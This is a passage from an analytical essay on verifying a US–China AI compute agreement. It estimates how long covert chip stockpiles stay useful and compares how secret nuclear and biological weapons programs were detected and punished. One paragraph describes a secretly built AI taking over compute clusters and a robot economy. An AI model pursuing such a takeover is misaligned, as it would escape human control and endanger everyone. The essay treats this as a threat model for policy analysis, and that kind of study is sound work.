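At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would use about 2.2 megawatts before cooling, which is within the range where Clymer's program found nothing. A site that stayed at 10 megawatts could hold about 45,000 of them. These figures depend on a projection for a single site, but the direction is hard to doubt.

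These installations are small by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the largest site of 2026 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, up from 100,000 in mid-2024. An agreement that covered only clusters of that size could rely on satellites to find most of them. An agreement with a lower limit would need to keep new chips out of secret sites, so that a state that had hidden accelerators beforehand would have only those older chips, which use more power.

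## How long hidden stockpiles and hidden chips keep their value

A hidden stock that its owner cannot renew gets older, but it can still last in three senses. Physical survival means that the items still work. Relative value is what they are worth against what rivals have. Absolute capability is what the owner can do with them, whatever rivals have. A well-kept musket still fires and can still kill, but it is of little use against machine guns.

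### Plutonium, warheads and germs

Bomb material lasts in all three senses. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock loses roughly 0.14 per cent in 50 years. Uranium-235 decays far more slowly. The americium that let inspectors date North Korea's plutonium also makes old plutonium more radioactive and so more hazardous to handle, but chemists can remove it. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed studies of the plutonium cores in American warheads and found that most types of core should last at least a century.

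Bomb material loses little value when rivals make progress. If North Korea did hide a bomb's worth of plutonium around 1990, it still has a bomb's worth, however much other countries have improved their warheads since.

Finished warheads need more care. Many designs use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to strengthen the explosion, and tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year. Explosives, batteries and electronics age too. A state hiding such warheads needs technicians and a supply of tritium, and either could expose the stockpile. Simple fission bombs don't need tritium.

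Chemical and biological agents differ widely in how long they last. Iraq's sarin was impure and often lost much of its strength within months, while its mustard agent kept well in sealed shells. Some that UNMOVIC tested in 2003 was still more than 90 per cent pure after over a decade. The inspectors thought that Iraq's old botulinum toxin would have lost most of its potency. Anthrax spores last much longer. British anthrax tests in 1942 left Gruinard Island, off Scotland, contaminated until a clean-up in 1986. A state can also let a biological stockpile spoil and keep a freeze-dried culture to grow more.

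### How long an accelerator works

The best public evidence on failures comes from the Llama 3 run mentioned earlier, in which Meta used 16,384 H100s for 54 days. Meta blamed 148 of the interruptions on faulty accelerators and another 72 on their memory. Over a year, that comes to

$$\frac{148 + 72}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 9\%.$$

The 9 per cent annual failure rate probably overstates permanent losses, because a chip that stops a training run may work again after a reset, and new hardware often has more faults in its first months. However, a covert project could not send broken chips back to the manufacturer. At 9 per cent a year, 62 per cent of the chips would survive five years and half would survive a little over seven. Some participants in the debate over the AI Futures Project's Plan A assume that most accelerators break within about five years, which would require an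 annual failure rate of at least 13 per cent.

Companies' accounts give a rough idea of how long they expect to use their servers. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. These periods reflect when companies expect replacement to make financial sense, which may be well before the hardware fails. Amin Vahdat, a Google executive responsible for AI infrastructure, said the same year that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use.

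Chips lose value relative to newer models faster than they break. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates H100-equivalents from the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion a second. Nvidia's B200, released about two years later, can perform about 4,500 trillion. After two years, more than 80 per cent of a hidden stock of H100s would still work, but each would have only 44 per cent of the B200's speed.

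The largest training runs have grown faster than individual chips have improved. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger supercomputers. If that growth continued, a cluster just big enough for today's largest run could supply less than a thousandth of the compute needed for the largest run five years from now.

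This is the basis for the claim that covert compute is self-limiting. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, write that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

### Plan A's covert project

The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Its authors, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), imagine that without it superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, would arrive in 2030. The deal delays it to 2040. In one branch China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The hidden share is

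$$\frac{500{,}000}{200{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%.$$

The world total agrees with AI Futures Project's 2025 *Compute Forecast*, which projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. One more year at that rate gives 225 million. The same group made both estimates, so this checks only that they are consistent.

The scenario's figure for hidden chips is lower than the group's own central estimate. The group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in online discussion of the plan, gives an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of world compute for a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal. On a world total of 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median at that time was 1.5 million, three times the scenario's figure. It covers what China could divert without giving the United States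 unambiguous evidence of a violation, and does not account for the chance that someone later finds the project.

Even 500,000 is a lot of compute by present standards. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s fit for training the most advanced models, a third of all such compute available to China. To hide 500,000 today, Beijing would have to divert about a fifth of the compute that wasn't rented, though that share should be smaller by 2029.

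Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations in 100 days. At the same rate, 500,000 would perform about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$. At the lower efficiency assumed earlier for Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, they would perform $2.2 \times 10^{27}$, still more than 2,000 times the largest training run the draft would allow.

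### Five years of hidden compute

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the hidden chips fails each year, and declared compute grows by a factor $G$. After $n$ years, the hidden share is

$$s_n = s_0\left(\frac{1-f}{G}\right)^n.$$

Better algorithms can offset the losses. If they let each chip do $a$ times as much useful training every year, the hidden stock's effective compute, measured in 2029 H100-equivalents, is

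$$E_n = C_0\,\big[(1-f)\,a\big]^n,$$

where $C_0$ is the number of chips at the start. Declared compute does not appear in this second formula. With 9 per cent of chips failing each year, effective compute rises as long as algorithms improve by more than 10 per cent a year.

The table uses $f = 9\%$, $G = 2.25$ and $a = 2.8$, a published estimate discussed below. It also gives the hidden share if the agreement freezes declared compute at 200 million H100-equivalents and owners replace only what breaks.

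| Start of year | Hidden chips working | Declared compute, growing | Hidden share, declared growing | Hidden share, declared frozen | Hidden effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 500,000 | 200 million | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.5 million |
| 2030 | 455,000 | 450 million | 0.10% | 0.23% | 1.3 million |
| 2031 | 414,000 | 1.0 billion | 0.041% | 0.21% | 3.3 million |
| 2032 | 377,000 | 2.3 billion | 0.017% | 0.19% | 8.5 million |
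| 2033 | 343,000 | 5.1 billion | 0.0067% | 0.17% | 22 million |
| 2034 | 312,000 | 11.5 billion | 0.0027% | 0.16% | 56 million |

When declared compute grows, the hidden share falls 92-fold in five years. Nearly all of that fall comes from the growth in declared compute, since chip failures alone would reduce the share by only 38 per cent. When declared compute is frozen, the share hardly changes. The last column applies in both cases, provided the covert project obtains the better algorithms. If the declared projects use the same algorithms, their effective compute rises too and the shares stay as shown.

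The growth rate is probably too high to last five years. At the 0.22 kilowatts per H100-equivalent derived earlier from Epoch AI's projection for a Google site, 11.5 billion H100-equivalents would need about 2,500 gigawatts, or most of the electricity the world now uses. Later chips should need less power, but growth might still slow. Even at 1.5-fold a year, the hidden share would fall to about 0.02 per cent, so the conclusion about relative value would still hold.

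### When the frontier stands still

The self-limiting argument assumes that everyone else keeps advancing, but many compute agreements are meant to prevent that, and Plan A also includes a pause. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two countries would stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years making it safe. Declared data centres would keep gaining chips, but nobody could legally use them to develop AI beyond that level. A covert project would then have to reach a fixed level of capability instead of catching a moving frontier, so its share of world compute would be a poor indicator of whether it could succeed.

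In a reply to critics, a Plan A co-author accepted part of this. He thought a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has vast computing power. It might gain more under a plan that dismantled the chip industry, where by 2040 it might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold while the rest of the world made no progress.

A critic argued the reverse. An AI built in secret still needs hardware to act on the world, and Plan A would leave it huge clusters and a robot economy to take over. It would have much less to take over in a world that had destroyed most of its chips. They disagree about whether the danger comes from what the hidden chips can do alone or from what the hidden AI could do with other people's machines. The author said it was not obvious which plan would be better.

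A compromise proposed in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. Its proponent thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The compromise would also bring the world closer to the frozen case in the table, where a hidden stockpile keeps most of its relative value.

### Better algorithms for old chips

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The 95 per cent interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. An earlier OpenAI study of image recognition (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year.

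*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) explains why smaller projects may benefit less from algorithmic progress. Earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments and review of other studies could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefit grows with compute, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models.

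The choice between these estimates matters a great deal for Plan A. One reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years if the deal came about a year before superintelligence. An author replied that compute drives progress and the covert project would have very little of it. About half of the 200 million declared H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so the hidden 500,000 would equal about 0.5% of the declared compute used for research.

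A rough calculation makes the reply easier to judge. Suppose the declared projects were one year from superintelligence, with 100 million H100-equivalents doing research. They would need 100 million chip-years of work. In $T$ years, a covert project with $C_0$ chips does

$$W = C_0\,\frac{r^T - 1}{\ln r}, \qquad r = (1-f)\,a.$$

Setting $W$ equal to 100 million gives the following times, again with 9 per cent of chips failing each year:

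| Yearly improvement in algorithms | With 500,000 hidden chips | With 1.5 million hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 10 years |
| 1.8-fold | 9 years | 7 years |
| 2.8-fold | 5.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.7 years | 3 years |

If algorithms did not improve, the hidden chips would wear out before the covert project was finished. All 500,000 together would do about 5.3 million chip-years of work, a twentieth of what the project needs. But the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project would take more than a decade matches only the slow end of the published range. Faster algorithms shorten the time much more than tripling the number of chips does.

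The calculation treats every gain in efficiency as equally useful to a small project, and leaves out researchers, data and experiments that need a very large cluster. It also does not account for new methods that depend on features old chips lack. The B200, for example, can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. These omitted factors mostly support Plan A's longer estimate, but a covert project that began with better models than the declared ones would need less time.

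Plan A acknowledges that algorithms could reach a covert project. It makes AI research public, so it does not try to keep published ideas from anyone. Instead, regulators would steer companies towards gaining capability from bigger training runs and away from new algorithms. Plan A also notes that some improvements spread poorly, including large collections of training tasks and software designed around particular hardware. In the online discussion, a participant who largely agreed estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

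Dependence on scale may protect an agreement less than that figure suggests. A covert cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be tiny compared with the declared total in 2029, but five times the size of the largest site in mid-2024. It could use any method that worked at 2024 scale, and would miss out only on improvements that require even larger clusters.

Another critic wanted governments to restrict AI research to people with security clearances. He feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. He also proposed placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups, but as another participant pointed out, both governments would learn of a breakthrough. They are the most likely violators because they are best able to run a covert project.

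Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* argues that once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and a deal between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible. He thinks cheap measures could delay this, but that preventing it might take authoritarian-seeming controls. He therefore wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a few decades at most.

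### Model weights do not wear out

A covert project may need its chips for only a few months. Once it has trained a model, it can copy the file of weights perfectly, and later chip failures do not damage the weights. In this respect weights are more like a freeze-dried culture, which can be stored and regrown, than a stock of sarin, which degrades.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs at least 13. Two standard servers, with 16 H100s in total, would hold one copy and leave some memory for its work. Scher and colleagues' draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s together without monitoring. The 312,000 hidden chips still working in 2034 could run about 19,500 copies, and each copy could handle several tasks at once.

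The model's usefulness is still limited by how many copies its owner can run. A state that wanted millions of AI researchers would need far more hardware than two servers, and its hidden stock of chips would be shrinking. The model would also lose value if declared developers overtook it, and other countries might have time to build defences against it. But during a pause nobody could legally overtake it, so it could keep its advantage for years. Its owner could also improve it with further training, which takes much less compute than starting again.

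Inspectors who found the cluster in 2034 could confiscate every chip, but they could not be sure they had found every copy of the weights.

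## How secret programs were discovered

A hidden cluster can stay useful for years only if nobody finds it. Past weapons programs give some idea of how long discovery takes, but people use "discovered" for four different events. First suspicion comes when an outsider notices a possible sign of the program. Confident detection comes when an intelligence service, or sometimes an inspectorate, concludes that the program exists. Public exposure comes when the public learns of that conclusion. Official confirmation comes when the state admits the program or international inspectors establish that it existed.

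### Eight programs

The dates below are approximate. Those for suspicion and detection depend largely on what officials later chose to disclose.

| Program | Start | First suspicion | Confident detection | Public exposure | Official confirmation | Decisive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1980s | June 1991 | Summer 1991 | July 1991 | A defector, then inspectors' photographs |
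| Iraq, biological weapons | 1985 | Late 1980s | Early 1995 | April 1995 | July and August 1995 | Records of growth medium, then Hussein Kamel's defection |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 1990s | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | February 2003 | Probably Western intelligence |
| Fordow | Disputed, 2007 at the latest | About 2006 | Early 2009 | 25 September 2009 | 21 September 2009 | Western intelligence, methods undisclosed |
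| North Korea, enrichment | Mid to late 1990s | Late 1990s | 2002 | October 2002 | 2009 to 2010 | Purchases abroad, then North Korea's own display |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | About 2005 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 to April 2008 | 2011, by the IAEA | Photographs from inside the building |
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1970s | Late 1989 | 1992 | 1992 | Vladimir Pasechnik |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1981 | July 1983 | July 1983 | By August 1983 | Autumn 1989 | Satellite images |

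The median time from a program's start to its confident detection was about six years. That figure is uncertain because there are only eight cases and several start dates are debatable. Natanz, for example, was detected about two years after construction began, but about fifteen years after Iran's first centrifuge purchases in 1987. Large construction projects were generally discovered sooner than work in existing buildings, and Biopreparat went sixteen years before it was confidently detected.

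Taking six years to detect a covert compute project could be too slow. By the earlier calculation, a covert project with 500,000 chips would reach superintelligence in about five and a half years if algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year.

Fordow is the one case where official confirmation came before public exposure. Iran wrote to the IAEA four days before the American, British and French leaders announced the plant. But Baker cites a report that Iran sent the letter only after learning that Western intelligence had found the site, so the disclosure should not be credited to Iran's duty to report.

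Intelligence services may also choose to delay exposure. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*, by the security analyst Thomas Saether, points out that a state whose site becomes public may add air defences or build another site. Israel bombed Syria's reactor before either government had said publicly that it existed. Syria had disguised the building as a Byzantine fortress, and Israeli soldiers reportedly collected environmental samples nearby before the attack.

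Confidence in an intelligence finding can also fall, as it did with North Korea's enrichment program. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that the country was trying to build a centrifuge plant, and American diplomats said that North Korean officials had admitted it. North Korea denied this. In 2007 an American intelligence official expressed only moderate confidence that the program was continuing.

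In November 2010 North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges and was already producing low-enriched uranium. Hecker saw the machines through an observation window and could not check whether they were running. Foreign monitors had been at Yongbyon until April 2009, so North Korea had equipped the hall in about a year and a half. That speed suggested it had first built and tested centrifuges at another site, which it did not show him.

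### Defectors and other informants

Pasechnik, the Biopreparat institute director, defected to Britain in October 1989 during an approved trip to France. Western analysts had suspected a Soviet biological program since the 1970s but disagreed about its size and purpose. He revealed that Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, was running much of it.

Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's first deputy director. By the time he moved to the United States in 1992, Russia had admitted violating the convention. His information therefore added little proof that the program existed, but it taught outsiders a great deal about how it worked. Specialists have been more cautious about some of his later claims, which concerned work he had not seen himself.

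Iraq admitted making biological weapons agents after UNSCOM pressed it about missing growth medium. Five weeks later, in August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. His defection, which people often credit with exposing the biological weapons, led Iraq to admit that it had also put the agents into bombs and missile warheads. Iraqi officials were afraid of what he might say. Two days before Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, interviewed Kamel in Amman, they took inspectors to a chicken farm Kamel owned and gave them crates containing more than half a million pages of documents.

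In that interview Kamel also said, largely correctly, that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This became widely known only in 2003, and Western governments continued to cite his defection as proof that Iraq hid things.

It is less clear who first detected Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, exposed the site at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, but the group was probably not the first to detect it. It described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel, and outside analysts publicly identified the site as a centrifuge plant only that December. Baker is persuaded by the argument that American intelligence had told the IAEA about Iran's sites before the announcement. The group may have learned of Natanz from its own informants or from a government.

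Human sources can also be wrong. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States presented his account to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and he later admitted he had invented it. Pasechnik's account held up partly because visitors could compare it with real buildings. An informant who reports a secret cluster should be able to identify a location, power supply or chip delivery that others can check.

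### No known major failure

Baker reviewed three areas of nuclear arms control and found that the strongest widely used verification system in each has no known major failure. These are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under three American-Russian missile treaties, and the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear tests. Weaker systems did much worse. For example, comprehensive safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

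The record of the strong systems is good, but few states have tested them. Baker calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. By Baker's count, Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while the protocol applied, and inspectors found undeclared uranium there. But the Varamin plant, the clearest example, had closed more than 15 years before inspectors took samples, so they uncovered old work rather than an ongoing violation.

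Iran also applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006, without ratifying it. If its nuclear archive is genuine, Iran was already planning the Fordow enrichment plant during that time, and inspectors did not discover the plan. This comes close to a clear failure, but the protocol was not legally in force and the plant's start date is disputed.

The missile treaties offer one serious test case, from 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Baker estimates that development had begun about five years earlier. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, so detection probably came in time to matter. American intelligence detected the missile without help from the treaty's inspections, which had ended in 2001.

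The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. This shows that the sensors work, but North Korea announced the tests itself, so they are weaker evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide.

Suppose the Iranian and Russian cases count as two attempts and two successes. If a system misses each attempt with probability $q$, it catches both with probability $(1-q)^2$. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

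$$q = 1 - \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78.$$

By the usual statistical standard, two successful detections are compatible with a system that misses three-quarters of attempts. The true miss rate is probably much lower, but the record alone can't show that.

A violation that nobody discovered would also be missing from the record. Baker acknowledges this but argues that most successful nuclear programs become known, because a state gains deterrence and prestige by revealing its weapons. New leaders may also disclose what their predecessors hid. These arguments are reasonable for nuclear weapons, although Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce theirs. They are weaker for AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model for research or cyber operations without revealing that it existed.

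Later events in Iran don't contradict Baker's claim, because Iran had stopped applying the protocol in 2021, but they do limit the claim's practical value. By 2026 the IAEA had lost track of uranium that inspectors had measured while they still had access. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about ten bombs.

Past performance may also be a poor guide if hiding becomes easier. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection has improved in bursts after crises, such as the discoveries in Iraq and the exposure of the Khan network. Technology that helps states hide programs can improve continuously because companies develop much of it for commercial reasons. They model the balance as

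$$RAI(t) = P(t) - D(t),$$

where $P$ is the ability to evade detection and $D$ the ability to detect. They set the starting values at 20 and 50, which gives detection a comfortable lead. These are assumptions rather than measurements, and the authors present the model as a way to compare scenarios, not as a forecast.

### Would AI researchers talk?

Intelligence mattered even where inspectors had a mandate. Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities, and routine safeguards were not the main reason for the investigation in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, it had special powers after the war.

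A covert AI project would probably have far fewer potential informants than Biopreparat, which employed about 30,000 people at its peak. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide. He guesses that criminalising the work would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If there were 30,000 researchers before the ban, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 would remain, spread across all illegal projects worldwide.

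Two historical examples give an idea of how much the workforce matters. Let $N$ be the number of people who know the project's purpose, $T$ its length in years and $\lambda$ the yearly chance that any one of them reveals it. The chance of at least one disclosure is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda N T}.$$

Suppose 500 people work on a covert AI project for five years, a total of 2,500 person-years. If Biopreparat employed 15,000 people on average for the sixteen years before Pasechnik defected, it had one such defection in 240,000 person-years. At that rate, the AI project would have a 1 per cent chance of exposure. Los Alamos had at least four Soviet spies during the Second World War, in perhaps 10,000 person-years of work, and at that rate the chance would be 63 per cent.

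These are crude guesses, and neither case matches a covert AI project. Many people at Biopreparat knew little about its purpose, and the spies at Los Alamos were passing secrets to their own country's wartime ally. Still, the range suggests that loyalty, fear and opportunity can matter more than the number of employees.

Rank also mattered, because Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel were all senior enough to see how the parts of a program fitted together. On a large training run, a more junior engineer might learn the essential facts, because the software has to be set up for a particular number of accelerators. But the engineer might not know that the site was undeclared, so an agreement could let employees check confidentially whether their workplace was on the register, without publishing a list of addresses.

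AI researchers move more freely than Soviet weapons scientists did. They change employers, attend foreign conferences and know colleagues at rival companies. A government could restrict travel for those it recruited, but their absence might be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be a weaker clue if AI researchers had already stopped publishing for commercial reasons.

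The AI industry currently protects its secrets poorly by military standards. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that outsiders could steal or monitor models even at the most advanced sites. A covert project might be less exposed, since a security service would probably run it and choose the staff. Iran tightened its controls after some of its nuclear scientists defected. The National Interest reports that Iran created an agency, Oghab-2, in 2008, partly to prevent leaks and watch scientists who travelled abroad.

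Legal protection would help whistleblowers least when their own government runs the secret program, which is when they would need it most. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it can't protect a Chinese engineer from the Chinese state, or an American with a security clearance who reveals a classified program to foreign inspectors. Russia jailed the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992, within weeks of his publishing an article about secret work on new nerve agents, though it later dropped the charges. An AI whistleblower in a similar position would need a safe way out of the country, preferably with family.

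AI researchers may have one motive for whistleblowing that many weapons scientists lacked. Scher and colleagues think that people in a secret project might fear superintelligence themselves. That seems plausible for some, but the project's leaders would try to recruit people who were less worried, or convince staff that the rival country was already cheating.

### Looking for covert AI projects

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. He informally ranks the eight by cost and benefit and puts whistleblowing first. Whistleblowing would need secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their relatives. He models the rewards on an American securities program that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

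A secret government project might never pay a fine, so other countries would have to fund the rewards. Large rewards and asylum would also attract false reports like Curveball's. Paying most of the money only after inspectors had confirmed a report would help discourage these.

Intelligence agencies also watch organisations and people already considered likely to break the rules, including their communications, hiring and chip rentals. They look for violators nobody has identified as well. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year, much sooner than most of the technical methods they review.

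The remaining five are less promising or depend on a lead:

- **Interviews** with researchers and officials. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own government might oversee them to prevent misconduct. That could put an official in the room with a frightened witness, and UNMOVIC found it hard enough to interview Iraqi scientists in private.
- **International search warrants**, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had accepted. Researchers usually keep notes and experimental records, so a search might find a good deal.
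- **Statements by leaders** that secret research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. Scher says this is not verification in the usual sense, though it might encourage employees to report violations.
- **Polygraphs**, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. In an example the US National Research Council published in 2003, a test that caught 8 of 10 spies among 10,000 employees would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people.
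- **Sting operations**, in which investigators pose as recruiters or as buyers of computing time.

Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects, partly because some research needs little hardware. He cites a finding that researchers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. Satellites could not find such an experiment, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep twice that many chips without monitoring. Larger clusters leave physical evidence, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat whistleblowing as a complement to other ways of detecting them.

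The draft agreement would not give its inspectorate an intelligence service. Scher and colleagues think such a service would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments would already have strong reasons to watch one another. The inspectorate would therefore depend on tips from governments, as the IAEA does, and would have the same difficulty judging whether a rival's tip is mistaken or meant to mislead.

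Automating AI research could undermine the use of human sources. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project will need compute but few human experts, so there will be fewer people who might defect or be recruited as spies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because cheap technical surveillance will come with a lot of disinformation and noise. Both may be right, in which case human sources would become more important but harder to find.

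### Guesses about the odds

Nobody has measured the chance of exposing a covert AI project, so the published odds are guesses. In the online discussion of Plan A, one critic put the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70 per cent. The critic assumed that the project had about 100,000 hidden chips, that the world had dismantled its advanced chip industry, and that both powers took the danger very seriously. A Plan A co-author thought it "very likely" that someone would detect a project with 500,000 chips, but gave no probability. The co-author was more confident about detection in 2040, when lie detectors and verification technology are better in the scenario.

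Even if the guess of 70 per cent is correct, the timing of discovery would still be uncertain. If the annual risk of exposure were constant over ten years, it would be about 11 per cent, and the risk over the first two years would be only 21 per cent. A project that needed two years would then have a nearly four-in-five chance of finishing unnoticed.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found signs in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Investigators had therefore documented somewhat less than half of the trade by the median estimate, and between a fifth and nearly all of it across the range.

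That is a respectable result for people without inspection powers, but much of the evidence came from American court cases and companies outside China. Tracing individual shipments also finds few chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million in total. At the earlier price of $31,000 each, that would buy only about 430 H100s. Proof that a chip was smuggled also doesn't show which building it is in now.

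## What followed detection

Finding a secret program achieves little if other governments cannot act on what they find. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in January 1961 in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" Governments were then arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, and he thought they were neglecting what to do next. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a state will not be deterred "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

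Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them. He divided the military measures into two kinds, as he had in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). Restorative measures, such as resuming its own tests, put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

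Restoration alone is a weak deterrent. Let $G$ be the gain from cheating unnoticed, $p$ the chance of detection and $C$ the penalty beyond restoration. If detection cancels the gain, a cheating state can expect

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,C.$$

Without a penalty, the expected gain from cheating is positive whenever detection is less than certain. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A penalty just over a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection is 90 per cent, but the penalty must be more than four times the gain if the chance is 20 per cent.

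The formula assumes timely detection, which means finding a breach early enough to stop the violator from benefiting. If detection comes too late, the violator keeps its bomb, and only the penalty can deter it.

### The IAEA's numbers

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in a timely way, but sets no figures for the quantities or the detection time. An advisory group proposed figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

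A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, if it had secretly prepared everything else. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary uses these times to set timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors should check:

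| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals can be longer for a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

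Cochran objects that a month is longer than the conversion time for the most sensitive material, so inspectors could meet their goal and still report a diversion after the state had finished the weapon parts. He also thinks a month is far too short for diplomacy, or even for the IAEA to write its report and the Board to pass it to the UN Security Council. Both criticisms seem right for a state that has everything ready, but North Korea did not, and other governments had years to respond.

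### North Korea

In July 1992, 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, inspectors noticed that its plutonium did not match its declaration. In February 1993, after its Board had seen American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and China, which had a veto, opposed sanctions. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect.

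A second crisis followed in 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods. The United States sought sanctions and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. But Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected enormous casualties if a strike led to war. Former president Jimmy Carter reopened negotiations by visiting Pyongyang.

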